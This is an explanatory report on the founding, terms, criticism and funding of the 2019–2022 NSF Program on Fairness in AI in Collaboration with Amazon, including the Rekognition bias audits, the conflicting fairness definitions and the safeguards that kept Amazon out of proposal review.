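# The NSF Program on Fairness in AI in Collaboration with Amazon: Its Founding and Terms

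## The March 2019 announcement and the research it called for

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency, and Amazon announced the NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon (FAI) in March 2019. They shared the cost of the program, which funded research on fairness in AI. An AI system is fair in this sense if it does not treat some people or groups unjustifiably worse than others, though fairness has several competing mathematical definitions. Critics objected within a day. Amazon sold AI systems of the kind the research might examine, and at the time it was disputing evidence that one of them was biased.

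Congress created NSF in 1950. It works mainly by giving grants and runs no laboratories of its own. In the first call for FAI proposals, NSF (2019) said it provided about a quarter of federal support for basic research at academic institutions. It received about 55,000 proposals each year and funded about 11,000 of them.

A call of this kind is known as a solicitation, an official document in which NSF invites proposals on a particular subject, normally for a limited period, and sets the rules. Under the definition in NSF's *Pre-Submission Information*, proposals submitted in response compete directly with one another for the money.

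Companies had helped fund NSF programs before 2019. Robert Margetta, an NSF spokesman, said in Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows* that the agency's computer-science directorate had run corporate partnerships for at least a decade. In the simplest arrangement, the company donates to NSF. For example, UIDP's *Industry Government Joint Solicitations* (2022) includes a 2022 call on national AI research institutes, for which IBM committed to annual unrestricted donations to NSF in support of one theme, intelligent agents for cybersecurity. Amazon instead had its own agreement with each research team, alongside NSF's grant.

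### The announcement

Amazon announced the program on 25 March 2019. VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019), published on 26 March, dated Amazon's news to the day before. Packt Hub, however, gave the 26th as the day proposals opened, and the earliest critical tweets it reproduced carry the same date.

Prem Natarajan, a vice president in the group behind Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, announced the program in a blog post. Natarajan (2019) wrote that Amazon and NSF would each commit up to $10 million in research grants over three years. He first gave a business reason, that the fairness of Amazon's machine-learning systems was "critical to establishing and maintaining our customers' trust". He added that the company needed academic researchers' help to keep biases in data out of the systems it built. Jim Kurose, who headed computer and information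 science and engineering at NSF, said in the same post that the program would support work on trustworthy AI, with fairness, openness and accountability built in from the start.

The two funders intended to call for more proposals in 2020 and 2021. They followed this plan at least through a 2021 solicitation, NSF 21-585, in which NSF (2021) lowered the budget range for each project.

### What NSF 19-571 asked for

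In the first solicitation, NSF 19-571, NSF argued that large-scale use of AI depends on public acceptance, and that people will accept AI only if it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness, in NSF's view, depends on researchers' ability to ensure, assess and demonstrate that AI systems are fair, transparent, explainable and accountable. The program's goal was therefore trustworthy systems that are "readily accepted and deployed to tackle grand challenges facing society". NSF expected the funded projects to bring about "broadened acceptance of AI systems" and so help the United States profit from the technology.

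That acceptance had to extend across groups that differ in age, gender, health, income, education, geography and cultural identity. NSF named data sampling, data selection and the choice of optimisation criteria as sources of bias. An optimisation criterion is the quantity a system is trained to maximise or minimise. If the criterion is overall accuracy, a system can score well while performing badly for a small group, because errors on that group have little effect on the total.

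NSF listed five broad topics and left the list open:

- designing fairness into AI systems;
- transparency, explainability and accountability;
- the factors that affect whether an algorithm is trustworthy;
- systems that make ethical decisions or help people make them;
- finding, reducing or preventing harmful biases in data and algorithms.

The announcement also gave examples of technical contributions. Teams might develop algorithms that adjust quickly when data from one part of the population differ from the rest, device interfaces that help people interpret an opaque system, statistical methods for detecting bias in a system already in operation, or metrics for piloting and evaluating new systems. They might also prove that certain definitions of fairness contradict each other.

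Every project had to "show computational innovation", and NSF expected the lead researcher to bring expertise in computing, though it invited contributions from psychology, statistics and other disciplines. Each proposal also needed a section on how the research would include development and testing, pilots, implementations or deployments, and on the fairness problems that arise there. NSF welcomed every area of application and named several, including speech, language, computer vision, logistics and education. Amazon had a business interest in most of these, as did much of the technology industry.

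### How two definitions of fairness can conflict

Simple arithmetic is enough to illustrate one item on NSF's list, the proof that fairness criteria can contradict each other. Suppose a bank uses a test to flag loan applicants who will fail to repay. Of the 100 applicants in group A, 50 will fail to repay, and of the 100 in group B, 20 will.

To treat the groups alike, the bank wants its test to catch the same share of future defaulters in each group, say 80%. It also wants the test to be right equally often when it flags someone, so that 80% of the people flagged in each group would in fact default.

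| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who will default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters the test flags (80%) | 40 | 16 |
| All applicants the test flags | 50 | 20 |
| Good applicants the test flags by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| All good applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Share of good applicants flagged by mistake | 20% | 5% |

The test meets both of the bank's requirements exactly, yet a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be mistakenly denied a loan as one in group B.

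The general formula shows why better engineering alone does not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that will default, *s* the share of defaulters that the test catches, and *v* the share of flags that are right. For every person in the group there are *sp* correct flags, and therefore *sp*(1 − *v*)/*v* mistaken ones. Dividing by the share of good applicants, 1 − *p*, gives the rate of mistaken flags:

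*s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *s* and *v* are the same for both groups, only *p* can differ. The rates of mistaken flags can then match only if the groups default equally often, the test catches no defaulters, or it never raises a false alarm. The bank could make the rates equal by letting the test flag 16 good applicants in group B instead of 4. But then only half of the flags in group B would be right, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

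So somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters, because mathematics does not settle it. The decision also matters to the test's vendor, who can accurately report the first two measures and call the product fair, while a critic can accurately report the third and call it discriminatory.

### The dispute over Rekognition

Amazon was already in a similar dispute over Rekognition, its image-analysis service, whose customers included police forces. Two outside tests of the service had produced unfavorable results.

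The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, ran one of them in July 2018. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the method. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and used Rekognition, on its default settings, to search it for every sitting member of Congress. The software returned 28 false matches. Nearly 40% of the members falsely matched were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Of the 535 members, roughly one in ten members of colour and one in twenty-five of the others were falsely matched.

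Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Rekognition gives each match a confidence score and discards matches below a threshold the user sets. The default threshold was 80%. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) called this acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying individuals. The spokesperson said that Amazon guided police customers to a threshold of at least 95%, while a company blog post gave the figure as 99%. Amazon repeated the test with a larger dataset and the stricter setting, and reported no misidentifications.

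This is a fair but limited point about the ACLU's numbers. The ACLU tested the product as Amazon supplied it, and a police department that never changed the default threshold would have got the same kind of result. A higher threshold also tends to make a system miss more true matches, so a buyer who sees a false-match rate of zero also needs to know how many true matches the system missed.

In the other test, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab measured how well commercial systems classified the gender of faces in a benchmark set. Amazon's system was wrong 8.66% of the time overall and 31.37% of the time for darker-skinned women. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii had done poorly in an earlier audit that named them publicly. Within seven months, all three had released new versions that cut their error rates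 for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, rejected the findings. He wrote in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the researchers had used an outdated version and had not disclosed their confidence threshold. He also objected that they had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, when the public worry was about facial recognition, which matches one face to another. Amazon tested the newest version on more than 12,000 images across six ethnicities and found no significant difference in accuracy.

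Wood was right that errors in classifying gender do not measure errors in matching suspects. But Raji and Buolamwini's result was about gender classification, which Amazon also sold, so his distinction does not refute their result for the version they tested. Outsiders also could not check much from a summary of an internal test. Government Technology reported that Buolamwini made this point in reply, saying that Amazon's claims relied on internal evaluations and that this was why she and Raji had done an external one.

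VentureBeat mentioned the MIT study in its report on the day of the announcement, and academics discussed the connection the next morning. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, incorrectly tweeted that Amazon would review applications, though NSF had excluded the company from selection. Nicholas Weber, who studies research funding at the University of Washington, had a better-founded complaint. He asked why Amazon's logo appeared at the top of a federal solicitation, something he had never seen before, and told VentureBeat that a better way for the company to help would be to "just give money to the National Science Foundation."

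Others welcomed the money. Bill Howe, a colleague of Weber's at the same university, called the program "really quite huge" for a subject that had long lacked dedicated funding. That August, the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) took a harsher view. It contrasts the Black women who took risks to expose faults in Amazon's product with the company, which then announced a fairness grant, and with academics who study ethics in the abstract.

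In June 2020, Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition software for a year, and in May 2021 it extended the pause until further notice, according to The Express Tribune's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

### Benkler's objection and NSF's reply

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, made a more general case against company funding in a commentary for the journal *Nature*. He accepted that companies' input on the future of AI was essential. But in a passage reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI*, he wrote that they could not keep "the power they have gained to frame research" on how their own systems affect society and on how to judge those effects morally. He wanted public money for independent research, and wanted governments to make companies share data with independent researchers.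 AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* lists two of his other examples, Facebook's investment in an AI ethics centre in Munich and a short-lived Google ethics board.

NSF replied in an email to AIwire that public-private partnerships bring real-world problems to university researchers, connect students with industry and help published results reach the market faster. It described the research as "pre-competitive", meaning it would precede any particular product, and expected it to produce open-source tools, public datasets and widely accessible publications. Amazon would not choose the projects, and its researchers would take part only if an awardee asked them to or agreed.

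Most of this doesn't address Benkler's complaint, which was about framing. A funder decides which questions there is money to ask before researchers are selected or results are published. Independent selection and open publication would be good replies if he had accused Amazon of picking friendly researchers or burying bad results. But open publication only lets people check the research that was done, and doesn't help with questions that nobody had the funds to pursue.

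NSF came close to agreeing with Benkler about the facts of framing. It considered the flow of problems from industry to universities a benefit. After the first awards, NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* went further and argued that "framing research questions in terms of real-world data and systems" would let companies apply the results quickly. There is a serious argument for this, because companies hold much of the information about how AI systems work in practice, and researchers who can see it will draw better conclusions. Benkler thought so too, which is why he wanted governments to demand the data, whereas FAI let Amazon decide what to offer.

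The phrase "broadened acceptance" is the best test of the disagreement. On a charitable reading, it means that researchers find out which systems are fair and people accept those. NSF's emphasis on assessing and demonstrating fairness supports this reading, as do some of the topics, such as methods for catching bias in a running system, which could embarrass any vendor, including Amazon.

A project to halve face recognition's error rate for darker-skinned women would fit NSF 19-571 easily. The rules don't forbid a project on whether the police should use the technology at all, which might call for a moratorium, as the ACLU did. But most researchers with a deadline would write a different proposal, because they would have to present this one as computational innovation, plan for work in real systems, and explain how a case for using less AI serves a program whose projects "will enable broadened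 acceptance".

Benkler's objection therefore has some force against the wording of the call, regardless of the safeguards that followed. Amazon's influence on that wording is harder to determine. The sentence about broadened acceptance appears almost word for word in both Natarajan's post and the solicitation, so the company at least endorsed it. But the NSF, which has a mandate to promote American science and prosperity, could well have written it unprompted.

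## How proposals were submitted and chosen

NSF alone judged the proposals. It used merit review, its ordinary procedure, in which NSF staff make the decisions with advice from outside experts.

### What a team had to submit

After the announcement in late March 2019, a team had until 10 May to send a letter of intent and until 25 June to send the full proposal. NSF required the letter and would return a proposal without review if the team had not sent one. It used the letters for planning, and the one-page synopsis in each helped it find suitable reviewers, but it did not judge the letters or give feedback on them. After sending the letter, a team could not change its lead researcher, or principal investigator (PI), or its lead institution, but it could change other members. By the 2021 call, NSF had dropped the letter.

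Only accredited US colleges and universities and US non-profits, such as museums, research labs and professional societies, could apply. Companies, including Amazon, were not eligible. An organisation could submit any number of proposals, but each person could take part in only one, whether as PI, co-PI or another senior member of the team. If someone appeared on two, NSF would keep the one that arrived first and return the other, so one member's mistake could rule out a whole team's proposal. NSF allowed no exceptions, "in order to treat everyone fairly and consistently".

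The main document was a project description of at most 15 pages. It had to contain three sections under set headings:

- "Transformative research" covered the team's questions and hypotheses, and why they mattered to fairness.
- "Embedding innovations in real systems" covered the plan for practical work and how the results would reach other people quickly.
- "Evaluation" covered the measures the team would use to test its hypotheses and judge its progress.

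NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked any of these or a separate collaboration plan of up to two pages. NSF estimated that a response to the call took 120 hours on average, and a forgotten heading could keep that work from being reviewed.

The required section on real systems did not suit some of the research the program invited. A team can prove that two definitions of fairness conflict without deploying anything, but its proposal still had to describe work in real systems, and reviewers would judge the proposal on that description.

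### From outside reviewers to a signed grant

An NSF program officer, who was a scientist, engineer or educator, oversaw the review of each proposal and usually picked three to ten outside experts to assess it. Applicants could suggest reviewers to use or avoid, but the program officer did not have to follow these suggestions.

Reviewers applied the two criteria that NSF uses for all proposals: intellectual merit, which is a project's potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, which are its potential to benefit society. A proposal had to satisfy both. Under each, reviewers considered how original the idea was, how sound the plan was, and whether the team had the skills and resources to carry it out.

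NSF added three review questions for this program, one for each compulsory section of the proposal. It asked reviewers how effectively the proposal addressed transformative research "responsive to the goals of the program", embedded its innovations in real systems and spread the results, and evaluated its own progress.

The reviewers' ratings were only advice. The program officer considered them along with other factors and recommended that NSF fund or decline the proposal. A division director acted on that recommendation. If the director approved funding, a grants officer checked the business and financial side and issued the grant. Only the grants officer could commit NSF's money, and a university that started hiring before the grant was issued did so at its own risk. Every PI, successful or not, received the reviews word for word, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the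 decision.

NSF tried to give applicants an answer within six months, which in this case meant by late December 2019. It announced the first ten recipients in March 2020, according to *Amazon–National Science Foundation Collaboration on Fairness in AI* (Wright, 2020), a post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research. NSF had expected to make six to nine awards.

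This procedure gives the program officer a lot of influence. A company could influence the outcome without a seat on the review panel if its staff could join the discussion in which NSF settled its recommendations.

### What NSF kept from Amazon

NSF excluded Amazon from both stages. Under the terms of the call, Amazon could not take part in the review, observe it or receive information about proposals, except for the totals it needed to evaluate the program: the number of proposals, the number of organisations that submitted them, and the number of proposals in each rating category. After the selection, NSF would also send Amazon some details of the winning projects so that the company could pay its share.

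Amazon could tell from the totals whether the program was popular and whether reviewers thought well of the proposals, but not who had applied. This protected both successful and rejected applicants. If a researcher proposed to audit Rekognition and NSF turned her down, Amazon would not learn from NSF that she had applied, or see her unpublished idea. That might have mattered to her because some rejected applicants would probably ask Amazon for money next. In the same call, NSF pointed applicants to the Amazon Research Awards, a separate source of money for fairness research.

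The reply to Benkler that AIwire published listed Amazon's exclusion from proposal selection first among the safeguards. NSF's 2021 call again gave Amazon no role in selection.

The exclusion applied to Amazon as a company, which left a gap because many academics who work on AI also consult for companies. NSF took care that reviewers had no conflict of interest "with the proposal", but a professor who consulted for Amazon might have no connection to any proposal. NSF set no rule for this case in the call, although its general policies may have covered it. The gap was probably small, since such a reviewer would have been one of several and an NSF officer made the recommendation.

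### What VMware and Intel were allowed to do

NSF had given other companies much more say. In a call for research on edge computing, which means processing data close to the devices that produce them, NSF (2018) involved the software company VMware in almost every stage of the review. VMware could comment on the choice of reviewers, and its staff could observe the panels. NSF would then share the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the company, after removing the reviewers' names. A joint working group of NSF and VMware program directors would coordinate the recommendations for awards, a discussion that Amazon could not join.

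Intel, the chip maker, had a similar position in a call on visual computing (NSF, 2014). Intel would conduct a separate review, and then a joint group of NSF and Intel staff would recommend projects. Under the review criteria, reviewers were also to consider whether a project's demonstrations would serve as a call to action for the industry, "specifically but not limited to Intel".

In NSF 19-598, a call on processor design with a deadline in November 2019, NSF again had proposals "reviewed by both NSF review panel and Intel review panel". Three of the four program officers listed as contacts worked for Intel. In describing the review, NSF did not explain how it would settle disagreements between the panels. The call shows that NSF was still willing to use such terms in 2019, but it is not evidence that NSF became more lenient after the Amazon program began, because only the deadline was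 new in this version.

NSF therefore chose to exclude Amazon. It gave no reason in the call, but one may have been the risk of a conflict of interest. Intel's engineers are well placed to judge whether a processor design will work, and Intel benefits if it does. Amazon's engineers would also have known a great deal about a method for detecting bias in commercial face recognition, for example, but Amazon sold face recognition and might have been better off if nobody funded the method.

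### Weber's objections

Nicholas Weber, the University of Washington researcher who had complained about Amazon's logo, also objected to the company's use of NSF's reviewers. He told VentureBeat that the arrangement let Amazon "piggyback on the NSF's peer review process", which many people consider the gold standard.

The exclusion does not answer this objection, and in one way strengthens it, because independent selection was part of what Amazon got for its money. If Amazon had helped to pick the winners, sceptics could have dismissed the projects as Amazon's, and the company would have gained less credit from having its name beside NSF's.

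But this does not seem to count heavily against the program, because the public also gained from having NSF's reviewers, rather than Amazon's managers, decide where the company's money would do the most good. Weber's proposal that Amazon simply donate to NSF would have relied on the same reviewers. A better argument for the proposal is that it would have removed Amazon's separate agreements with the research teams.

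Excluding Amazon from the review was a good safeguard against the company rewarding friendly researchers or blocking its critics. It had less bearing on the program's goals, which NSF issued in both its own name and Amazon's. Reviewers had to consider how well each proposal served those goals, so they were judging proposals against aims that Amazon had endorsed.

The program's goals probably had only a modest effect on reviewers' judgments. In the review question, NSF described the goals as fundamental computer science, perspectives from several disciplines where appropriate, and a contribution to fairness. It did not mention the "broadened acceptance" of AI that it promised elsewhere in the call. A reviewer who kept to the question had no reason to mark a project down because its results might embarrass a vendor. Any effect probably came earlier, when researchers chose what to propose.

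Weber had a higher opinion of NSF's partnerships with Intel and VMware. He told VentureBeat that those companies helped research by contributing software and hardware, whereas Amazon was in no position to provide cutting-edge AI. But if the concern is who chose the projects, the Amazon partnership compares favorably, because Intel and VMware helped choose them and Amazon did not.

Weber was also mistaken about the logo. In tweets reproduced by Packt Hub, he wrote that overt advertisement in a particular solicitation was "(I think) completely new", and dangerous. But the archived VMware call, which NSF posted 13 months before the Amazon announcement, has an image labelled "VMware logo" in its header, directly above the company's name. NSF's 2014 call has a company logo in the same place, labelled "INTU logo", evidently by mistake, since the name underneath is Intel's. Both calls were for specialised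 engineering research, which may be why Weber, a scholar of research funding, had not come across them.

Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist, was also surprised. He tweeted the next day to ask whether anyone had seen a joint program like this before, and correctly noted that Amazon had no part in selection. There had been such programs, but mostly in fields where the sponsor's products were not in dispute.

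Precedent does not settle whether including Amazon's logo was a good idea. Weber also complained that Amazon got this placement for part of $7.6 million, when it made billions from AI that he considered unfair and harmful. On a call for fairness research, unlike one for faster processors, a logo can suggest that a federal agency considers the company responsible on the subject, as well as showing who is paying. The Rekognition tests had put Amazon's responsibility in doubt. NSF could have named Amazon as a funder in the text and left out the logo.

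### Applicants who also worked for Amazon

A company can also influence a program through the people who apply. In 2019, NSF placed "no restrictions or limits" on who could serve as principal investigator. Amazon could not submit a proposal itself, but a professor who worked part-time for Amazon could submit one through a university, and NSF had no special rule for such cases.

By 2021, NSF's call for proposals limited participation by anyone currently employed by Amazon, consulting for it or under an active agreement to provide services to it. Such people could not take part in their Amazon role, but could take part if they held a primary appointment elsewhere, such as a university post, and acted strictly in that capacity. NSF warned that it might return without review any proposal that broke this rule.

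The rule stops Amazon's full-time researchers from joining a team as Amazon staff. It does much less to prevent divided loyalties, because a professor who consults for Amazon can still win a grant by applying as a professor. Nobody can easily check whether such a person thought of a research question as a professor or as a consultant. A stricter rule would have barred everyone on Amazon's payroll, but it would also have excluded some academics who know firsthand how commercial systems work.

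The rule probably began with the 2020 call, NSF 20-566. NSF described the 2021 call as a revision of that one and listed only one significant change, a lower budget range. NSF would normally have listed a new restriction on who could apply, so the rule was probably already in place. But NSF said the changes "include" those it listed, so it may have left some out. In either case, the rule came too late for the first competition, in which NSF chose the first ten projects.

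## How the money was pledged, divided and paid

The two pledges of up to $10 million each came to about $20 million for the whole program. NSF expected a total of $7.6 million for the first call alone. Early reports sometimes mixed these figures. VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research* first described a commitment of up to $10 million, then repeated the critics' point that Amazon would pay only part of $7.6 million. Amazon's pledge covered three years of calls, so the smaller figure did not mean that it would pay less than it had promised. Henry Kautz, whose division at NSF ran the program, confirmed both the $10 million and $20 million figures in 2021, in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*.

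NSF planned six to nine awards in the first round, each worth $750,000 to $1.25 million. The round's $7.6 million could fund six awards at the maximum ($7.5 million) or nine at the minimum ($6.75 million), but not nine at the maximum ($11.25 million). Three rounds of that size would total $22.8 million, somewhat more than the partners had pledged.

The $7.6 million in the call almost certainly included Amazon's share, though NSF did not break the figure down. The award sizes were for whole projects, regardless of who paid, and six to nine such projects would cost about $7.6 million. Government Technology reported that Amazon would provide half of the sum. For the 2021 call, which had the same expected total, UIDP lists the $7.6 million as "NSF + Company funds".

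The best evidence is the list of winners in Amazon Science's *The 10 fairness-in-AI projects funded by the National Science Foundation*. The ten amounts add up to $7,599,930, which is $70 less than the $7.6 million in the call, and at least one amount includes money from both funders.

### From one budget to two agreements

Each team sent NSF one budget for the whole project, "without regard to the two funding organizations", and did not ask Amazon for money. NSF did not let universities offer their own money, so a rich university could not make its proposal look like better value. Each team also had to budget for at least one senior member to attend two program meetings a year, one near Washington and one in Seattle. If several universities worked together, one of them applied and passed money on to the others.

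Once NSF had chosen a project, payment worked as follows:

1. NSF and Amazon told the principal investigator how they would split the cost and asked for revised budgets.
2. NSF sent Amazon the information it needed to prepare its own agreement.
3. NSF issued a grant for its part. This was either a standard grant, in which NSF commits the full sum at the start, or a continuing grant, in which it commits the money in instalments.
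4. Amazon made a separate agreement for its part, which could be a contract or a gift.

The choice between a contract and a gift could matter to a university because a contract can impose detailed obligations, while a donor normally expects little in return.

For the second step, NSF gave Amazon the names and email addresses of the principal investigator and co-investigators, their institutions, and the amount each institution requested from NSF, by year and in total. NSF publishes most of these details anyway.

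VentureBeat reported a more serious concern, that Amazon could review the budget and negotiate terms before signing. Weber complained that it was unclear "what the responsibilities to researchers are" when they submit a budget to NSF. His complaint was fair, because NSF did not explain in the call for proposals how the partners would decide on the split, or what would happen if a university and Amazon could not agree. The partners said only that they intended to support every selected project jointly, and that each would manage its own agreements at its own discretion.

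Amazon therefore had some bargaining power, even though it had no say in selection. A team that rejected Amazon's terms might have kept the NSF grant but lost more than a third of its planned budget. Amazon does not seem to have used this power to drop projects it disliked, since its published lists for 2020 and 2022 include all the winners.

### The University at Buffalo's award

Because each project had two agreements, NSF's records understate what the teams received. The University at Buffalo's *UB receives $800,000 NSF/Amazon grant to improve AI fairness in foster care* (2020) describes a typical case. Every year, more than 20,000 young people in the United States age out of foster care without rejoining their families. Caseworkers can offer services such as vocational training, but usually find out who needs help only after a crisis. The Buffalo team planned an algorithm that would identify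 those who need help earlier and help allocate services fairly. Because people disagree about what is fair here, the team would consult caseworkers and a council of young people who had recently left care.

The university announced $800,000 from the two funders together, and Amazon listed the same amount. NSF's record of the award, as copied by the grants website Grantome, lists only $468,631 for the project, which ran from January 2020 to December 2022. NSF explains in its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* that the budgets in its award listings include only its own money. The remaining $331,369, about 41% of the total, is Amazon's part.

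The team's lab lists a higher total of $816,000 in University at Buffalo's *Funding*. It does not explain the extra $16,000, which may have been a later supplement.

The funding for three projects from the 2022 round can be split in the same way. Maryland Today's *Researchers Work to Make Artificial Intelligence Genuinely Fair* gives both funders' parts for two projects at the University of Maryland. For a project at the University of Iowa, Corridor Business Journal's *Amazon, NSF give grant to UI researchers to make algorithms less discriminatory* gives the joint total, and the list of that year's winners in Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* gives NSF's part.

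| Project | Joint total | NSF | Amazon | Amazon's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, foster care | $800,000 | $468,631 | $331,369 | 41% |
| Maryland, graduate admissions | $1,000,000 | $625,000 | $375,000 | 37.5% |
| Maryland, machine translation | $628,000 | $393,000 | $235,000 | 37% |
| Iowa, less discriminatory algorithms | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | 37.5% |

Amazon paid less than half in all four cases. Government Technology could still be right about the first round, because only the Buffalo project belongs to that round and Amazon may have paid more towards the round's other projects.

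The 2022 list can also mislead anyone adding up the program's cost. For both Maryland projects, the "award amount" matches NSF's part alone, whereas in the 2020 list Amazon used the same label for Buffalo's joint total. The thirteen amounts in the 2022 list add up to about $6.26 million, but Amazon announced in the same article that the winners would receive up to $9.5 million. The difference of about $3.2 million is probably Amazon's contribution.

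### Weber's alternative

Weber wanted Amazon to give its money to NSF and leave the rest to the agency. Some researchers who study companies like Amazon don't take their money, to avoid a conflict of interest. Government Technology reported his fear that these researchers would not apply, even though no other federal program suited their work so well. The program could then lose some of the people best placed to criticise the industry.

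NSF soon ran a program of roughly the kind he had in mind. In 2021, it issued a call, Resilient & Intelligent NextG Systems (RINGS), for research on advanced communication networks. According to UIDP, the companies named in the call committed to contribute to NSF each year, and NSF would use the money to fund the winning proposals. RINGS was much larger than a round of FAI, with 36 to 48 planned awards and $37.5 million to $40 million from NSF and the companies together.

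A donation helps a research team because the team deals with only one funder and one set of terms, and no company can hold up part of its budget. The company also has to commit its money before it knows who has won, whereas Amazon could wait for the names. A donation would not entirely solve Weber's problem, though, because a researcher who objected to Amazon's money on principle would still be spending some of it, even if she had no direct relationship with the company.

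Separate agreements also have advantages. They make it possible to find out how much a company paid towards a particular project, as the Maryland figures show, which is harder once NSF has pooled the money. They may also make a company more willing to contribute, since it keeps control of its own funds. NSF had used them before the 2021 call for FAI proposals. UIDP lists a $6 million digital infrastructure program from 2020 in which NSF and VMware paid through separate agreements.

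NSF defended its partnerships mainly by pointing to the links they create between universities and industry. Kautz told Nextgov, for example, that students might learn of job opportunities through Amazon's involvement. These benefits are real, but they don't depend on how the money is paid. Amazon could have donated its share to NSF and still offered advice and internships to any team that wanted them.

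On balance, Weber's design looks better for research that may embarrass its sponsor. NSF knew of that design at the time, since it issued the RINGS call (NSF 21-581) around the same time as the last FAI call (NSF 21-585), which used separate agreements.

Benkler would have gone further and relied on public money. NSF could have afforded this, at least for a program the size of FAI. Amazon's full pledge came to about $3.3 million a year, while the agency's annual budget was nearly $8.1 billion. But the White House had proposed cutting that budget by more than $1 billion for 2020, and NSF would have had to take the $3.3 million from other research.

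### Three rounds of awards

NSF and Amazon held all three planned competitions. NSF chose ten projects in the round announced in 2020, eleven in 2021 and thirteen in 2022, 34 in total.

The first round funded ten projects, more than NSF had expected, but together they cost no more than planned. NSF seems to have managed this by giving some teams less than the $750,000 minimum they were allowed to request. Four of the ten amounts in Amazon's list are below that minimum, and the smallest is $300,000, for a Johns Hopkins University study of racial disparities after heart surgery.

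For the last round, NSF lowered the award range to between $600,000 and $1 million, "to accommodate expected program subscription and available funding". It expected ten to twelve awards totaling $7.6 million. It made thirteen, and NSF (2022) put the total at up to $9.5 million, a quarter more than planned. The average was about $730,000 per project, slightly less than the first round's $760,000 despite the lower range.

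The money supported some research that could have been uncomfortable for Amazon. NSF (2021) announced a project on organising crowds of people to detect bias in machine learning. In 2022, a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won an award to create tests of whether speech recognition works equally well for people with different accents or disabilities. Amazon had an interest in the results because it sells Alexa, which relies on speech recognition.

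The partners probably spent more than $20 million in all. The first and third rounds came to as much as $17.1 million. If the total were $20 million, that would leave $2.9 million for the second round's eleven projects, or about $264,000 each, much less than the average in either of the other rounds.

NSF probably exceeded its own $10 million. If it paid half of the first round and all of the $6.26 million in Amazon's 2022 list, it spent slightly more than $10 million on those two rounds alone. On the same assumptions, Amazon paid about $7 million in those rounds. It would have reached $10 million by paying about $270,000 towards each of the eleven second-round projects, which is within the range of its known contributions. Amazon may well have paid close to its full pledge, although a pledge of "up to" $10 million did not require it to.

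NSF's last call for FAI proposals closed in August 2021, and the agency now lists the program as archived. Kautz had described FAI as a three-year program, so it appears to have ended on schedule. Projects could run for up to three years, so the last ones would have finished in about 2025 unless NSF extended them.

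## What Amazon could ask of awardees, and who could use the results

A team that won an award had to deal with Amazon for up to three years. In NSF 19-571, NSF distinguished between help from Amazon that a team could refuse and demands it had to meet. It also set out who would have rights in the results.

### Help a team could refuse

Amazon researchers could advise a project if the awardee asked them to, or if NSF asked and the awardee agreed. They could also host the team's students as interns. NSF stated that the researchers would not try to "control or direct the research", and a team could ignore their advice. Amazon could offer software, including prototypes, and computing infrastructure, but no team had to accept either.

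Such help could be valuable. VentureBeat quoted a draft roadmap in which the Computing Community Consortium wrote that universities lacked the datasets, specialised computers and trained engineers that big technology companies had. But a team that builds its experiments on a company's prototype needs the company to keep supplying that prototype. This could make the team reluctant to publish a result that embarrasses the company, even though the team was free to refuse the prototype at the start.

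Government Technology reported that Weber thought Amazon would benefit too, by gaining access to the winners and insight into the researchers and institutions that applied. Amazon did gain access to the winners, but NSF gave it only totals for the applicants.

### Reports, calls and meetings

Amazon could require a team to write project reports in a format it specified and to take part in phone calls, meetings or on-site reviews. NSF could join the calls and meetings. NSF set no limit on how often Amazon could ask for any of this.

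These duties were in addition to NSF's own reporting rules. The PI had to send NSF an annual report at least 90 days before the end of each budget period and a final report within 120 days of the end of the grant. The PI also had to write a public summary, which NSF would post exactly as submitted.

Each team also had to send someone to the two yearly program meetings, where it would meet other researchers and people from government and industry. NSF spokesman Robert Margetta told Government Technology that the Seattle meeting would take place at Amazon.

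Teams also had to acknowledge both funders in their reports and publications. NSF's suggested wording included a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own and did not necessarily reflect those of NSF or Amazon. The acknowledgement gave Amazon some credit for the research, but readers could also see from it that the company had helped pay for the work.

Reports and calls give a funder some influence even if it has no authority over the research. For example, if an Amazon manager asked on every call why a team was testing Amazon's product rather than a competitor's, the team might switch products in the hope of getting more money from the company. NSF could discourage this by joining the calls, though it had no duty to do so.

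### What Amazon could learn from a team

Two confidentiality rules limited what Amazon could find out. The general rule was that teams should not give Amazon any information they did not intend to share widely, and Amazon did not seek such information. A stricter rule required teams to leave anything non-public or otherwise confidential out of reports, discussions and presentations. NSF also promised not to show Amazon the project reports it received.

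The rules differ on unpublished results. Suppose a team discovers in March that a speech recogniser fails for some accents, and plans to publish in September. The general rule lets the team tell Amazon in March because it intends to share the finding widely, but the stricter rule makes it wait until the finding is public.

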